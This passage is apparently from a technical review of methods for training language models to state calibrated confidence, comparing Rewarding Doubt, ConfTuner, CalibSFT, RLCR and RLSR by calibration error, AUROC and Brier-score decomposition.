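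Bani-Harouni and colleagues compared PPO-M and PPO-C with an untrained Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA. PPO-M had an ECE of 0.326 and an AUROC of 0.527, PPO-C had 0.361 and 0.544, and the untrained model had 0.346 and 0.586. Neither corrected model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than chance on this dataset. The comparison can't show what either correction improved, because the corrected models got 57% and 53% of the questions right and the untrained one got 63%. The low AUROCs would not be surprising even if the corrections worked as intended. Correcting a preference for high confidence removes an incentive to overstate it, but the model learns which answers should get low confidence only if the reward model can identify the wrong ones.

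### Training confidence on a fixed answer

The 2025 methods replaced agreement counts, listeners and reward models with a direct check of whether the answer was right. SaySelf's reward had already used such a check, so the newer methods mainly removed the compute-heavy preparation that came before it. Li and colleagues report that SaySelf's training data required nine million sampled responses and LACIE's required 100,000, while their own method used 2,000.

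In Rewarding Doubt, the model writes its answer first. The training then treats the question and answer as fixed, so only the stated confidence, a whole number from 0 to 10, can change the reward. If c is that number divided by 10, the reward is log c for a right answer and log(1 − c) for a wrong one. This is the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule like the Brier score.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues keep the confidence c between 0.001 and 0.999 because the logarithm of zero is infinite. Their printed formula for wrong answers applies the limit at the wrong end, which leaves the penalty at 100% confidence infinite, but their text describes the range correctly. Before rescaling, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.69 at 50% confidence, 2.3 at 90% and 6.9 at 100%. A model that maximizes this reward should therefore state a confidence of 10 rather than 9 only if its chance of being right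 is above 97.8%. Under a Brier penalty, the threshold would be 95%.

Training Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA took seven days on one graphics processor and left accuracy unchanged at 63.1%. ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023, and AUROC rose from 0.586 to 0.859. REL fell from at least 0.120 to at most 0.023, while RES rose from at most 0.040 to at least 0.084. Discrimination contributed between a quarter and just over half of the fall in the Brier score if the untrained model was about equally overconfident in all its answers. That assumption fits the untrained model's tendency to state a confidence of 8 or more. RLCR's improvement on HotpotQA came much more from calibration.

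Much of the information that the trained model used was available before training. In the untrained language model, the answer's token probability had an AUROC of 0.780, agreement among ten samples had 0.821, and a probe had 0.817. These signals came with different prompts and slightly less accurate answers, so they are only loosely comparable with the trained model's 0.859. But the untrained model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.586, so it clearly left out much of the information in these signals.

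Models with larger gains in discrimination didn't always have larger gains in calibration. After training, Qwen2.5-3B had the highest AUROC (0.907) but the worst ECE (0.148). A probe on the same model had a lower AUROC (0.798) but a much better ECE (0.019). After recalibration, the trained model's confidence would probably be more useful than the probe's.

#### A Brier loss on the confidence tokens

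ConfTuner reaches a similar goal by supervised training, without a reward. The model writes an answer, and a program marks it right or wrong. At the point where the model would write its confidence, it has a probability qᵢ for each possible number i from 0 to N. The loss is the average squared error over all those numbers:

loss = Σᵢ qᵢ (y − i/N)²

If the model gives probability 0.8 to "90%" and 0.2 to "40%" and the answer is wrong, the loss is 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.68. Li and colleagues prove that the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to the true chance of being right.

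Reinforcement learning with a Brier penalty would pursue the same average by sampling a confidence and scoring it. ConfTuner computes the average exactly, which removes the noise from sampling. It doesn't fully solve the problem of confidence values that the model almost never states. The slope of the loss with respect to the model's score for number i is

qᵢ × [(y − i/N)² − loss]

so a number with almost no probability changes very slowly, however good it would be. The advantage is that it changes a little on every example, whereas reinforcement learning has to sample it first.

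Li and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 HotpotQA examples each, which took about four minutes on four processors. On HotpotQA, Llama 3.1 8B's ECE fell from 0.480 to 0.041 and its AUROC rose from 0.688 to 0.738. REL fell by at least 0.19 and RES rose by at most 0.083, so better calibration accounted for at least two thirds of the combined improvement. Ministral-8B's discrimination improved more, with its AUROC rising from 0.520 to 0.791, perhaps because it started close to chance.

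The loss covers only the confidence, but the same weights produce the answers, so training changed the answers somewhat. Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 36.2% to 33.2%. Ministral's fell by 6 points on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no reasoning questions, and rose by 5 on TruthfulQA. Fixing the answer during training therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will give the same answers afterwards, though it nearly did with Rewarding Doubt.

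In a cleaner test of ConfTuner, Li and colleagues trained Llama to rate answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the training couldn't change the answers. Compared with GPT-4o's own stated confidence, average ECE over five datasets fell from 0.164 to 0.097, and average AUROC rose from 0.595 to 0.628. Most of the AUROC gain came from StrategyQA, where it rose from 0.524 to 0.649. On the other four datasets it rose by less than 0.02, so with the answers held constant, the improvement was mostly in calibration.

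#### What ConfTuner's confidence draws on

ConfTuner's discrimination also seems to depend largely on information the untrained Llama already had. The untrained model's P(True) averaged an AUROC of 0.669, and ConfTuner averaged 0.674. Their ECE differed far more, at 0.343 for P(True) and 0.108 for ConfTuner. On TriviaQA, P(True) ranked answers considerably better than ConfTuner did, with an AUROC of 0.775 against 0.682.

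Li and colleagues also froze the model and trained only a single layer that computes confidence from the model's final internal state. When they initialized this layer with the model's own word representations, it averaged an AUROC of 0.656 and an ECE of 0.131. Training the rest of the model therefore added little.

They also tested how well the trained Llama could judge its confidence from the question alone, by prompting it to state its confidence before answering. Average AUROC dropped from 0.674 to 0.643. This suggests that most of the model's discrimination comes from recognising which questions it is likely to get wrong, though it may settle on an answer before writing it. ECE worsened more, rising from 0.108 to 0.177.

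### The results compared

Arrows in the table go from the value before training to the value after it. "Retrained" marks Li and colleagues' versions of the 2024 methods, and the RES column gives the lower and upper limits on RES derived from AUROC.

| Method and model | Test set | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | REL at least | RES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaySelf, retrained, Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 36.2% → 36.5% | 0.48 → 0.34 | 0.69 → 0.66 | 0.231 → 0.113 | 0.023–0.087 → 0.016–0.074 |
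| LACIE, retrained, Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 36.2% → 18.5% | 0.48 → 0.30 | 0.69 → 0.72 | 0.231 → 0.087 | 0.023–0.087 → 0.014–0.067 |
| LACIE, original, Llama 3 8B (listener's confidence) | TriviaQA | – | 0.19 → 0.12 | 0.57 → 0.72 | – | – |
| PPO-M (after only) | TriviaQA | 57.5% | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.106 | 0.001–0.013 |
| PPO-C (after only) | TriviaQA | 52.6% | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.130 | 0.001–0.022 |
| Rewarding Doubt, Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA | 63.1% → 63.1% | 0.35 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.86 | 0.120 → 0.001 | 0.005–0.040 → 0.084–0.167 |
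| Rewarding Doubt, Qwen2.5-3B | TriviaQA | 41.9% → 41.9% | 0.53 → 0.15 | 0.60 → 0.91 | 0.284 → 0.022 | 0.007–0.048 → 0.118–0.198 |
| ConfTuner, Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 36.2% → 33.2% | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.69 → 0.74 | 0.231 → 0.002 | 0.023–0.087 → 0.034–0.106 |
| ConfTuner, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 29.0% → 28.6% | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.69 → 0.72 | 0.398 → 0.177 | 0.018–0.077 → 0.024–0.089 |
| ConfTuner, Ministral-8B | HotpotQA | 31.6% → 30.4% | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.52 → 0.79 | 0.458 → 0.011 | 0.000–0.009 → 0.045–0.123 |

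The evidence for improved discrimination is strongest for Rewarding Doubt. Its AUROC rose by 0.27 or more on both models in the table with no loss of accuracy, and its RES ranges before and after training don't overlap. ConfTuner also raised AUROC on all three models, but its main effect for Llama and Qwen was on ECE. The retrained version of SaySelf mainly lowered ECE. The errors originally reported for SaySelf combine calibration, discrimination and accuracy, and the PPO-M and PPO-C figures have no matching baseline, so neither set shows which component training improved.

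LACIE raised the listener's AUROC, but its retrained version shows that AUROC can mislead when the answers change. AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.72, yet both limits on RES fell. Accuracy halved, perhaps because the model declined to answer more questions, and this cut UNC from 0.231 to 0.151. Confidence ranked the new answers slightly better, but there was less variation in correctness for it to explain.

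We can't rank Rewarding Doubt against ConfTuner from the table, because they used different training data and test sets. Both tested Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, where Rewarding Doubt raised the model's AUROC from 0.677 to 0.879 and ConfTuner raised it from 0.602 to 0.682. But Rewarding Doubt trained the model on TriviaQA questions and ConfTuner trained it on HotpotQA. They also used different prompts and rules for marking answers right.

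### Results on other kinds of question

Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested their TriviaQA-trained Llama 3 8B on two multiple-choice datasets. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115 and AUROC rose from 0.508 to 0.665. On CommonsenseQA, ECE stayed about the same (0.282 before and 0.293 after), while AUROC rose from 0.543 to 0.639. The trained confidence carried over better than the probe, as RLCR's had. The probe had done well on TriviaQA, but its AUROCs on these datasets were only 0.551 and 0.537.

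ConfTuner's gains in discrimination also carried over from HotpotQA to the four datasets outside its training data, where average AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.66 for Llama, from 0.60 to 0.68 for Qwen and from 0.52 to 0.65 for Ministral. One exception was Ministral on StrategyQA, where AUROC barely moved, from 0.513 to 0.515, although ECE fell from 0.281 to 0.182.

The choice of training questions mattered a good deal. When Li and colleagues trained Llama on GSM8K's grade-school maths problems instead of HotpotQA, its ECE on HotpotQA still fell from the untrained model's 0.480 to 0.231, but its AUROC there also fell, from 0.688 to 0.655. On TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.190 to 0.100 and AUROC stayed at about 0.60. Training on HotpotQA raised AUROC on GSM8K from 0.503 to 0.701, almost the same as training on GSM8K itself. Damani and colleagues saw a similar asymmetry with RLCR. A model can apparently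 learn from maths problems to state lower confidence in general without learning which of its factual answers are more likely to be wrong.

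## What limits how well stated confidence separates right from wrong answers

Most of the training methods so far have improved calibration more than discrimination. One reason is that reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence values a model tries, and models try very few. Another is that a model's stated confidence doesn't reflect all the information about correctness in its token probabilities, internal state and repeated answers.

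### Confidence values that models rarely state

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, by Shuoyuan Wang and colleagues, examines how few different confidence values models use. Three open models (Qwen3-8B, Google's Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B) answered each of about 37,000 maths problems ten times and stated a confidence each time. Each model stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of its responses. Qwen3-8B gets 39% of held-out problems from the same collection wrong, so it must state at least 50% confidence in most of its wrong answers.

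Reinforcement learning is slow to change this, and the reason follows from how a model chooses a number. Suppose that after a particular answer the model picks one of several confidence values. Value cᵢ has a score ηᵢ, which training can adjust, and the model states cᵢ with probability

πᵢ = exp(ηᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ηⱼ)

If the answer has probability p of being right, the average Brier reward for stating cᵢ is

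uᵢ = −p(1 − p) − (cᵢ − p)²

and the average reward over all the values is J = Σⱼ πⱼuⱼ. Raising ηᵢ makes cᵢ more likely and every other value less likely in proportion. The resulting change in πⱼ is −πᵢπⱼ for each other value and πᵢ(1 − πᵢ) for cᵢ itself. Multiplying these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives the gradient, which is how fast the average reward rises with the score:

∂J/∂ηᵢ = πᵢ(uᵢ − J)

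The bracketed term is how much better cᵢ is than the model's average choice. The gradient is also proportional to how often the model already states cᵢ, however good cᵢ is. The gradient of ConfTuner's loss has the same form.

For example, suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and a model states 95% confidence 98% of the time and 30% confidence the other 2%. The rewards are −0.6325 for stating 95% and −0.21 for stating 30%, and the average is −0.624. The gradient on 30% is 0.02 × 0.414, or about 0.008. If the model stated each value half the time, the gradient would be 0.106, about 13 times as large. The gradient on 95% is equal and opposite, so the probability of stating 95% falls just as slowly.

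Sampling makes this worse. Wang and colleagues used eight attempts at each question, so a confidence value that the model states 2% of the time has only a 15% chance of appearing at all. In the other 85% of cases, the training algorithm has no example of the better value to reinforce.

The derivation describes a slow start to learning more than a permanent barrier. GRPO, the training algorithm, also divides rewards by their spread within each group of attempts, which can enlarge small differences, but the derivation treats that spread as fixed. Still, stated confidence remained concentrated on a few values through training. After RLCR, three values accounted for 68% of the model's responses on the mathematics tests.

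A narrow range of stated values also directly worsens the Brier score. If a model's stated confidence always differs from the true probability p by at least δ, its expected squared error is at least p(1 − p) + δ². For an answer with a 30% chance of being right and a model that never states less than 70%, this minimum is 0.21 + 0.16 = 0.37. The RLCR-trained Qwen3-8B got 90.8% right on MATH-500 and 51.8% on the harder MinervaMath, but its average confidence on the two differed by only 9.7 percentage points.

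### How CalibSFT widens the range

Wang and colleagues propose adding a stage of supervised training, CalibSFT, before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each training question and mark each one right or wrong. They then set each response's target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a question in 20 of 50 attempts, its right answers get a target of 70% and its wrong ones 20%. The targets still average 40%, which is the question's success rate.

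If the targets were success rates alone, right and wrong answers to the same question would get the same target, and the model would not learn to tell them apart. Using only the outcome would give noisy targets of 0% and 100%. An equal mix of the two cuts the variance of the targets for a given question by about 73%, and it keeps the target at 50% or above for every right answer and at 50% or below for every wrong one. In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues found that a model trained on the equal mix had an AUROC of 0.797 on mathematics, compared with 0.733 with success rates alone and 0.681 with outcomes alone.

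If a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, the mix produces confidence targets that are too close together. For an answer the model could recognise as certainly wrong, the ideal confidence would be 0%, but the target on the question above would be 20%. Reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule can correct this afterwards.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* had already introduced DCPO, a method that uses the success rate within a group of attempts as a less noisy training signal. According to *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, DCPO's confidence reward is minus the absolute gap between the stated confidence and a similar mixed target. This rewards stating the median target rather than the mean. If the target is an equal mix of the answer's correctness and a 60% group success rate, it is 80% for right answers and 30% for wrong ones. A model that can't tell them apart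 then gets the highest average reward by always stating 80%.

CalibSFT also balances the training data. Many questions are so easy or so hard that the model gets them right or wrong on all 50 attempts, so 61% of the raw targets are exactly 0 or 1. The researchers therefore drew 349 responses for each of 100 target values, 34,900 in all. The model learns the target confidence from every response, but the reasoning and answer only from correct ones, so that it doesn't imitate its own mistakes.

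The extra stage takes about 9 GPU-hours of training, compared with 127 for an RLCR run. But collecting the 50 samples per question takes another 147 GPU-hours. Collecting only ten per question reduces that to 32, and several reward methods can use the same samples.

### Results for five reward methods

The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with five confidence rewards, each with and without CalibSFT. Four (RLCR, DCPO, CoCA and C3RL) train answers and confidence together, while Rewarding Doubt trains confidence in a model that has already completed RLVR. The tests covered eight mathematics datasets and eight others, mostly factual questions and reading. Arrows in the table point from results without CalibSFT to results with it, and each figure is an average over eight datasets.

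| Training | Maths AUROC | Maths ECE | Other AUROC | Other ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.719 → 0.799 | 0.344 → 0.142 | 0.657 → 0.612 | 0.469 → 0.255 |
| RLVR | 0.732 | 0.315 | 0.642 | 0.515 |
| RLCR | 0.824 → 0.863 | 0.145 → 0.086 | 0.694 → 0.713 | 0.312 → 0.182 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.811 → 0.870 | 0.169 → 0.143 | 0.699 → 0.739 | 0.240 → 0.189 |
| CoCA | 0.807 → 0.856 | 0.200 → 0.185 | 0.668 → 0.712 | 0.241 → 0.189 |
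| DCPO | 0.782 → 0.851 | 0.122 → 0.104 | 0.681 → 0.728 | 0.324 → 0.173 |
| C3RL | 0.684 → 0.797 | 0.281 → 0.144 | 0.622 → 0.630 | 0.480 → 0.174 |

On mathematics, RLCR alone raised AUROC from the untrained model's 0.719 to 0.824 and cut ECE from 0.344 to 0.145. C3RL improved calibration, lowering ECE to 0.281, but worsened discrimination, lowering AUROC to 0.684. C3RL had the model state its confidence as a digit from 0 to 9, and 83% of the trained model's responses on mathematics used the same digit, which left very little to rank answers by.

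Adding CalibSFT improved both averages for all five methods on both groups of tests. Accuracy also rose, by 1.2 percentage points on mathematics and 1.5 on the other tests. AUROC on mathematics rose by 0.04 to 0.11, depending on the method. For RLCR, the gain held up over three training runs with different random seeds. AUROC averaged 0.821 without CalibSFT and 0.863 with it. CalibSFT also raised Gemma4-E2B's AUROC under RLCR, from 0.705 to 0.740 over six datasets.

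Outside mathematics, CalibSFT mainly helped calibration. It lowered RLCR's ECE from 0.312 to 0.182 but raised its AUROC by only 0.019. Without reinforcement learning, CalibSFT cut ECE from 0.469 to 0.255 but also lowered AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612. The fall was largest on trivia, where AUROC went from 0.758 to 0.641 on TriviaQA and from 0.749 to 0.643 on PopQA. The model had learned from mathematics to be less confident, but its confidence became a worse guide to which facts it had wrong.

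Training on the balanced data also made the model underconfident on easy questions, because the average target was about 50%. On GSM8K's grade-school problems, where the model was right about 94% of the time, CalibSFT alone raised ECE from 0.034 to 0.306. RLCR then lowered it to 0.028. Reinforcement learning seems to correct this kind of error well, because CalibSFT had already made the better values common enough for the model to sample them.

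Murphy's identity can be applied to single datasets, though not to these averages. On MinervaMath, DCPO's accuracy was 50.6% with or without CalibSFT, so UNC stayed at 0.25. CalibSFT lowered DCPO's Brier score from 0.317 to 0.205 and its ECE from 0.291 to 0.088. If REL is close to its lower limit, the square of ECE, then REL fell from 0.084 to 0.008 and RES rose from 0.017 to 0.053. Better calibration would then account for about two thirds of the improvement in Brier score, and better discrimination for the rest.

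On the reading test DROP, CalibSFT improved DCPO's discrimination (AUROC rose from 0.593 to 0.759) but worsened its calibration (ECE rose from 0.023 to 0.136). The original model looked well calibrated because its confidence stayed close to its 83% accuracy. CalibSFT helps users who only need to find the likely errors, but it hurts those who take the stated confidence at face value, since the Brier score worsened from 0.133 to 0.165.

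### Why AUROC fell in training but rose in testing

The table conflicts with another result in the same paper. Wang and colleagues plot AUROC during training and conclude that RLCR lowers calibration error without the model learning to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They report in the appendix that AUROC fell during training with RLCR, CoCA and DCPO, from 0.708–0.735 to 0.641–0.680. Yet the finished models had AUROCs of 0.824, 0.807 and 0.782 on the mathematics tests, all well above the untrained model's 0.719.

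The rise in test AUROC looks real. With RLCR, AUROC rose on several datasets, including MATH-500 (0.652 to 0.765) and GSM8K (0.679 to 0.787), although it barely changed on MinervaMath (0.608 to 0.616). *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* reports separate RLCR runs on the same model and training collection, where AUROC over seven mathematics tests was 0.644 for the untrained model and 0.831 after RLCR.

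The paper doesn't state which answers the training curves cover, so any explanation is a guess. A likely explanation is that they cover the questions used for training. For these three methods, the training procedure discards every question that the model answers correctly on all eight attempts or on none, and those are the questions where knowing the difficulty helps most. If success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, a model that states the success rate as its confidence has an AUROC of 5/6, or about 0.83. Discarding those questions lowers the AUROC to about 0.74, even though the stated confidence doesn't change. As a model improves, it also answers more of the easier questions correctly on every attempt, and discarding them could make the curve fall further.

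The curves and the table also seem to use different answers. The curves start at ECEs between 0.238 and 0.258, while the untrained model's ECE on held-out problems from the same collection is 0.339.

If this explanation is right, the model trained with RLCR learned a good deal about which questions it can't solve, but little about which of its answers are wrong on questions it sometimes solves. That is still discrimination, so it is too strong to conclude that the model learned none.

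### Does a wider range of values improve discrimination?

CalibSFT raises the number of different confidence values a model uses. Wang and colleagues measure this by how many equally common values would have the same entropy, a standard measure of spread, as the values the model states. For RLCR on mathematics, that number rose from 7 to 49.

Discrimination doesn't need many distinct confidence values, however. With success rates spread evenly as above, stating them exactly gives an AUROC of 0.83. Rounding them into five equally common levels gives 0.82, and three levels give 0.80. The values don't have to be low either, since Model C's 99% and 80% rank its answers as well as Model B's 90% and 30%. Low values matter for calibration on hard questions, but discrimination depends more on whether right answers tend to get higher values than wrong ones.

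Tests with different confidence formats fit this. After CalibSFT and RLCR, AUROC on mathematics was 0.796 with the words "low", "medium" and "high", 0.841 with digits from 0 to 9, and 0.863 with two-decimal probabilities. Going from ten values to a hundred added only about 0.02. In the word format, CalibSFT added 0.06 even though it didn't change the number of choices, which was three.

Balancing the targets made little difference to AUROC before reinforcement learning. A version of CalibSFT trained on unbalanced targets gave 76% of its answers a confidence of 0% or 100% and used the equivalent of only 3.3 confidence values. Its AUROC was 0.817, slightly better than the balanced version's 0.799. Wang and colleagues argue that the balanced version's wider range helps during the reinforcement learning that follows, which is plausible given the gradient result. But they don't report reinforcement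 learning from the unbalanced version, which would test this. CalibSFT also gives the model many examples of its own right and wrong answers with suitable confidences, and these examples may explain much of the gain.

### What the written number leaves out

At the point where a model writes its confidence, it has a probability for every digit, and it then samples one. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* tested how much information this step loses by replacing the written number with the average over the digit probabilities. A model that gives 60% probability to writing 0.9 and 40% to writing 0.8 would get a confidence of 0.86. This requires no retraining and doesn't change the answers. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on mathematics:

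| Training | AUROC, written number | AUROC, digit average | Brier, written number | Brier, digit average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.644 | 0.765 | 0.453 | 0.424 |
| RLVR | 0.775 | 0.864 | 0.204 | 0.203 |
| RLCR | 0.831 | 0.852 | 0.171 | 0.171 |
| DCPO | 0.848 | 0.858 | 0.198 | 0.191 |

Averaging improves discrimination by breaking ties, since two answers marked 0.9 can have had quite different chances of being marked 0.8. It also removes the randomness of sampling, whose variance adds to the squared error. The added error is 0.01 if a model is equally likely to write 0.9 or 0.7. Most of the gain here seems to come from small changes in order and from breaking ties, because AUROC rose a lot while the trained models' Brier scores hardly changed.

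RLVR doesn't reward confidence, yet its digit average ranked answers as well as RLCR's, within the margin of error. With the written number, RLCR had led by 0.056. This suggests that much of RLCR's improvement to discrimination in mathematics comes from training models to write a number that reflects information RLVR models already have. RLCR was still better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.163 for the digit average compared with 0.192 for RLVR.

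After confidence training, the digits contain little more information than the written number. Wang and colleagues made a similar calculation for their RLCR model and found that AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.836 on mathematics and from 0.694 to 0.697 elsewhere. Any large further gain must come from information that doesn't yet affect the digits.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* tries to extract that information with a method called CREDO. It reserves two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and uses their relative probability as the confidence. Training can then adjust that probability directly, without waiting for the model to sample a useful number. In one run on mathematics, it had an AUROC of 0.933. The method also changes how the model learns its answers and raised accuracy to 75.3%, so part of the gain in AUROC may come from having different errors to detect. The model also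 no longer writes out its confidence, so people who see only its text can't see it.

### Stated confidence, agreement and internal state on the same questions

Confidence can also be measured from repeated answers and from the model's internal state. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg compare both with stated confidence. They fixed their hypotheses and pass rules before the main experiment, and tested five Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on six sets of 500 questions. Three sets were factual, two from PopQA and one from SimpleQA. The other three were mathematics, one from GSM8K and one each from the easier and harder levels of MATH.

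For stated confidence, the model chose one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and the researchers converted these to fixed probabilities. For agreement, they sampled ten answers to each question. For the internal signal, they trained a probe on the model's state at the end of the prompt, before it began to answer. They trained the probe to predict whether the ten answers would disagree more than usual, without using data on whether those answers were right.

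The researchers had predicted that agreement would be the best calibrated signal and stated confidence the worst. The pooled ECEs, which were nearly equal, didn't bear this out. For a like-for-like comparison, the researchers turned to the 842 questions that had all three signals. The models answered 28% of these correctly:

| Signal | ECE | REL | RES | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
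| Internal probe | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement of ten samples | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

The uncertainty term of the Brier score (UNC) is 0.202 for stated confidence, the probe and agreement. Agreement had the worst calibration, with twice the ECE of stated confidence, but also the best Brier score. Its calibration error term (REL) was only 0.006 higher than that of stated confidence, while its resolution (RES) was 0.032 higher. Resolution measures how well a score separates right from wrong answers, and higher resolution lowers the Brier score. Stated confidence achieved 16% of the maximum resolution, the probe 25% and agreement 31%.

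Ghosh, Kumar and Garg appear to have recalibrated the models' stated confidence separately for each combination of model and question set before scoring it, so its good calibration here doesn't come from the models themselves. When they asked the models for a number from 0 to 100, 87% of the replies were 90 or higher, far above the models' accuracy. The low REL shows that recalibration works, but the low RES shows that the recalibrated confidence still separates right from wrong answers poorly.

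Separate recalibration probably also makes stated confidence look more discriminating than it is. It moves each combination's confidence towards that combination's accuracy, so differences in difficulty between combinations add to the RES of every signal. The correlation between stated confidence and the internal signal was 0.086 before recalibration and 0.83 afterwards, and the researchers attribute the higher value mostly to these differences. If differences in difficulty accounted for 0.02 of each signal's RES, for example, then within a combination agreement would have nearly four times the RES of stated confidence, instead of twice.

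A model's stated confidence also depends on how the researcher asks for it. The study used three formats: the number from 0 to 100, the five labels, and a choice to answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for passing. The rank correlations between the formats were 0.126, 0.247 and −0.069, far below the 0.60 the researchers had required. With this scoring, answering has a positive expected score whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds, yet models passed 27% of the time when they had stated a confidence of 90 or more. A better prompt might therefore bring out some of the missing information, although no format agreed well enough with the others to suggest which one to use.

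The study covered only one family of small, older models without confidence training, and its 842 questions came from only 10 of the 30 combinations. The comparison leaves out the 7-billion-parameter base model because it used essentially two of the five labels. The gap may be smaller in models trained to state confidence. After training with Rewarding Doubt, for example, Llama 3 8B's stated confidence had a higher AUROC on TriviaQA than agreement among ten samples from the untrained model.

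The probe had a higher RES than stated confidence even though it read only the question, which suggests that the models' internal state contains usable information they don't state. But some of that information is in the question's wording. On 9 of the 11 combinations of model and factual question set with a valid probe, a simple classifier based on the question's words predicted disagreement at least as well as the probe did at its earliest useful layer. At their best layers, the probes beat the classifier on all 24 valid combinations, though choosing the best of 21 layers inflates their results.

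Agreement among sampled answers is harder to reflect in a stated number than digit probabilities are, because a model that writes one answer has no access to the nine others it might have written and would have to predict how much they would vary. The probes could partly predict this before the model wrote anything. At their best layers, their AUROC for predicting disagreement averaged 0.88 on factual questions and 0.79 on mathematics.

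## Training aimed at separating right from wrong answers

Training with a Brier penalty encourages both better calibration and better discrimination, but models tend to improve calibration more easily. Some newer methods target discrimination more directly by rewarding a model for giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, training it to state how often it would repeat the same answer, or adding further signals to a Brier objective.

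### Rewarding the order of confidence values

In 2024, *When to Trust LLMs* (2024) proposed a reward for stating higher confidence in better responses. *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a simple objective of this kind. It takes a better and a worse attempt at the same question, with stated confidences cᵢ and cⱼ, and charges

loss = max(0, m − (cᵢ − cⱼ))

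where m is the margin by which the better attempt should lead. With a margin of 0.2, the loss is zero if the two attempts get 90% and 70%, and also if they get 30% and 10%. It controls the gap between the numbers but not their level, so it can't calibrate them by itself. Both attempts answer the same question, so a model can't lower this loss just by knowing which questions are hard.

In *ORCE*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply a ranking reward to answers the model has already written. They estimate from several completions how likely each answer is to be right, and reward the model for giving likelier answers higher confidence. They report better calibration and better detection of wrong answers, with accuracy largely unchanged. A ranking reward aims to improve detection, but ranking alone doesn't guarantee better calibration. An overconfident model's stated confidence may still move closer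 to its true accuracy as it learns to give some answers lower numbers.

#### A reward based on risk and coverage

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, consider a user who accepts only the most confident answers. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the error rate among the i most confident answers, averaged over every i, and lower is better. A model that always states the same confidence has an AURC equal to its overall error rate, which is 0.40 for Model A. Models B and C both have an AURC of about 0.19.

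Their method, RLSR, turns this measure into a reward. It pools N attempts, ranks them from least to most confident, and gives the attempt at rank r the weight

αᵣ = 1/N + 1/(N − 1) + … + 1/(N − r + 1)

A right answer scores +αᵣ and a wrong one −αᵣ. With four attempts, the weights from bottom to top are 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08, so an error at the top loses about eight times as much as one at the bottom. The main experiment pooled 1,536 attempts, 32 at each of 48 questions, which makes the top weight about 7.9 and the bottom one less than 0.001.

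The average reward over a pool is 1 − 2 × AURC if tied attempts each receive the average of their weights. Models B and C both receive about 0.62, and Model A receives 0.20. Model C would receive the same reward if it stated 2% and 1% instead of 99% and 80%. The Brier score, by contrast, places A between B and C. A reward based only on ranking does not favor B's accurate labels over C's, so the finished model's calibration depends on its calibration before training and on how training happened to change it.

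RLSR may also push confidence towards the extremes. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is αᵣ(2p − 1), which rises with rank if p is above 50% and falls if p is below 50%. Sorting answers by p is still best for the pool as a whole, because raising one answer lowers others. But the training algorithm credits each attempt only with its own reward, so an answer with a 60% chance of being right has its highest expected reward at the top rank, just like one with a 95% chance. SaySelf's simpler reward, +c or −c, had the same weakness.

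#### Results with RLSR

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions with some of the evidence missing, and tested it on two HotpotQA sets:

| Method | AURC | ECE | Accuracy of most confident 10% | Accuracy of most confident 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% | 41.8% |
| RLCR | 0.51 | 0.05 | 53.5% | 50.4% |
| RLSR | 0.44 | 0.24 | 66.0% | 57.2% |

RLSR had the best AURC, but its ECE was almost five times RLCR's. Luo and colleagues report AURC, while most papers report AUROC. AURC also improves when a model gets more answers right, so to remove that effect they compared confidence on questions that all three models got right or all three got wrong. RLCR's confidence averaged 45% on right answers and 39% on wrong ones, while RLSR's averaged 89% and 52%. The size of those gaps depends partly on the labels, as it did for Models B and C, but the accuracy of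 the most confident answers also favors RLSR.

The comparison probably makes RLSR look somewhat better than it should, because Luo and colleagues' own run of RLCR seems to have discriminated much less well than Damani and colleagues' original. A model that discriminates as well as the original did on HotpotQA should be far more accurate on its most confident tenth of answers than on its most confident half, but in Luo and colleagues' run the difference was only three points.

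On six other datasets, RLSR averaged an AURC of 0.41, against 0.46 for RLCR and 0.44 for the untrained model. The lead disappeared when the pool was cut from 1,536 attempts to 1,024, which raised RLSR's AURC on the same datasets to 0.47. Most of that increase came from the two mathematics sets.

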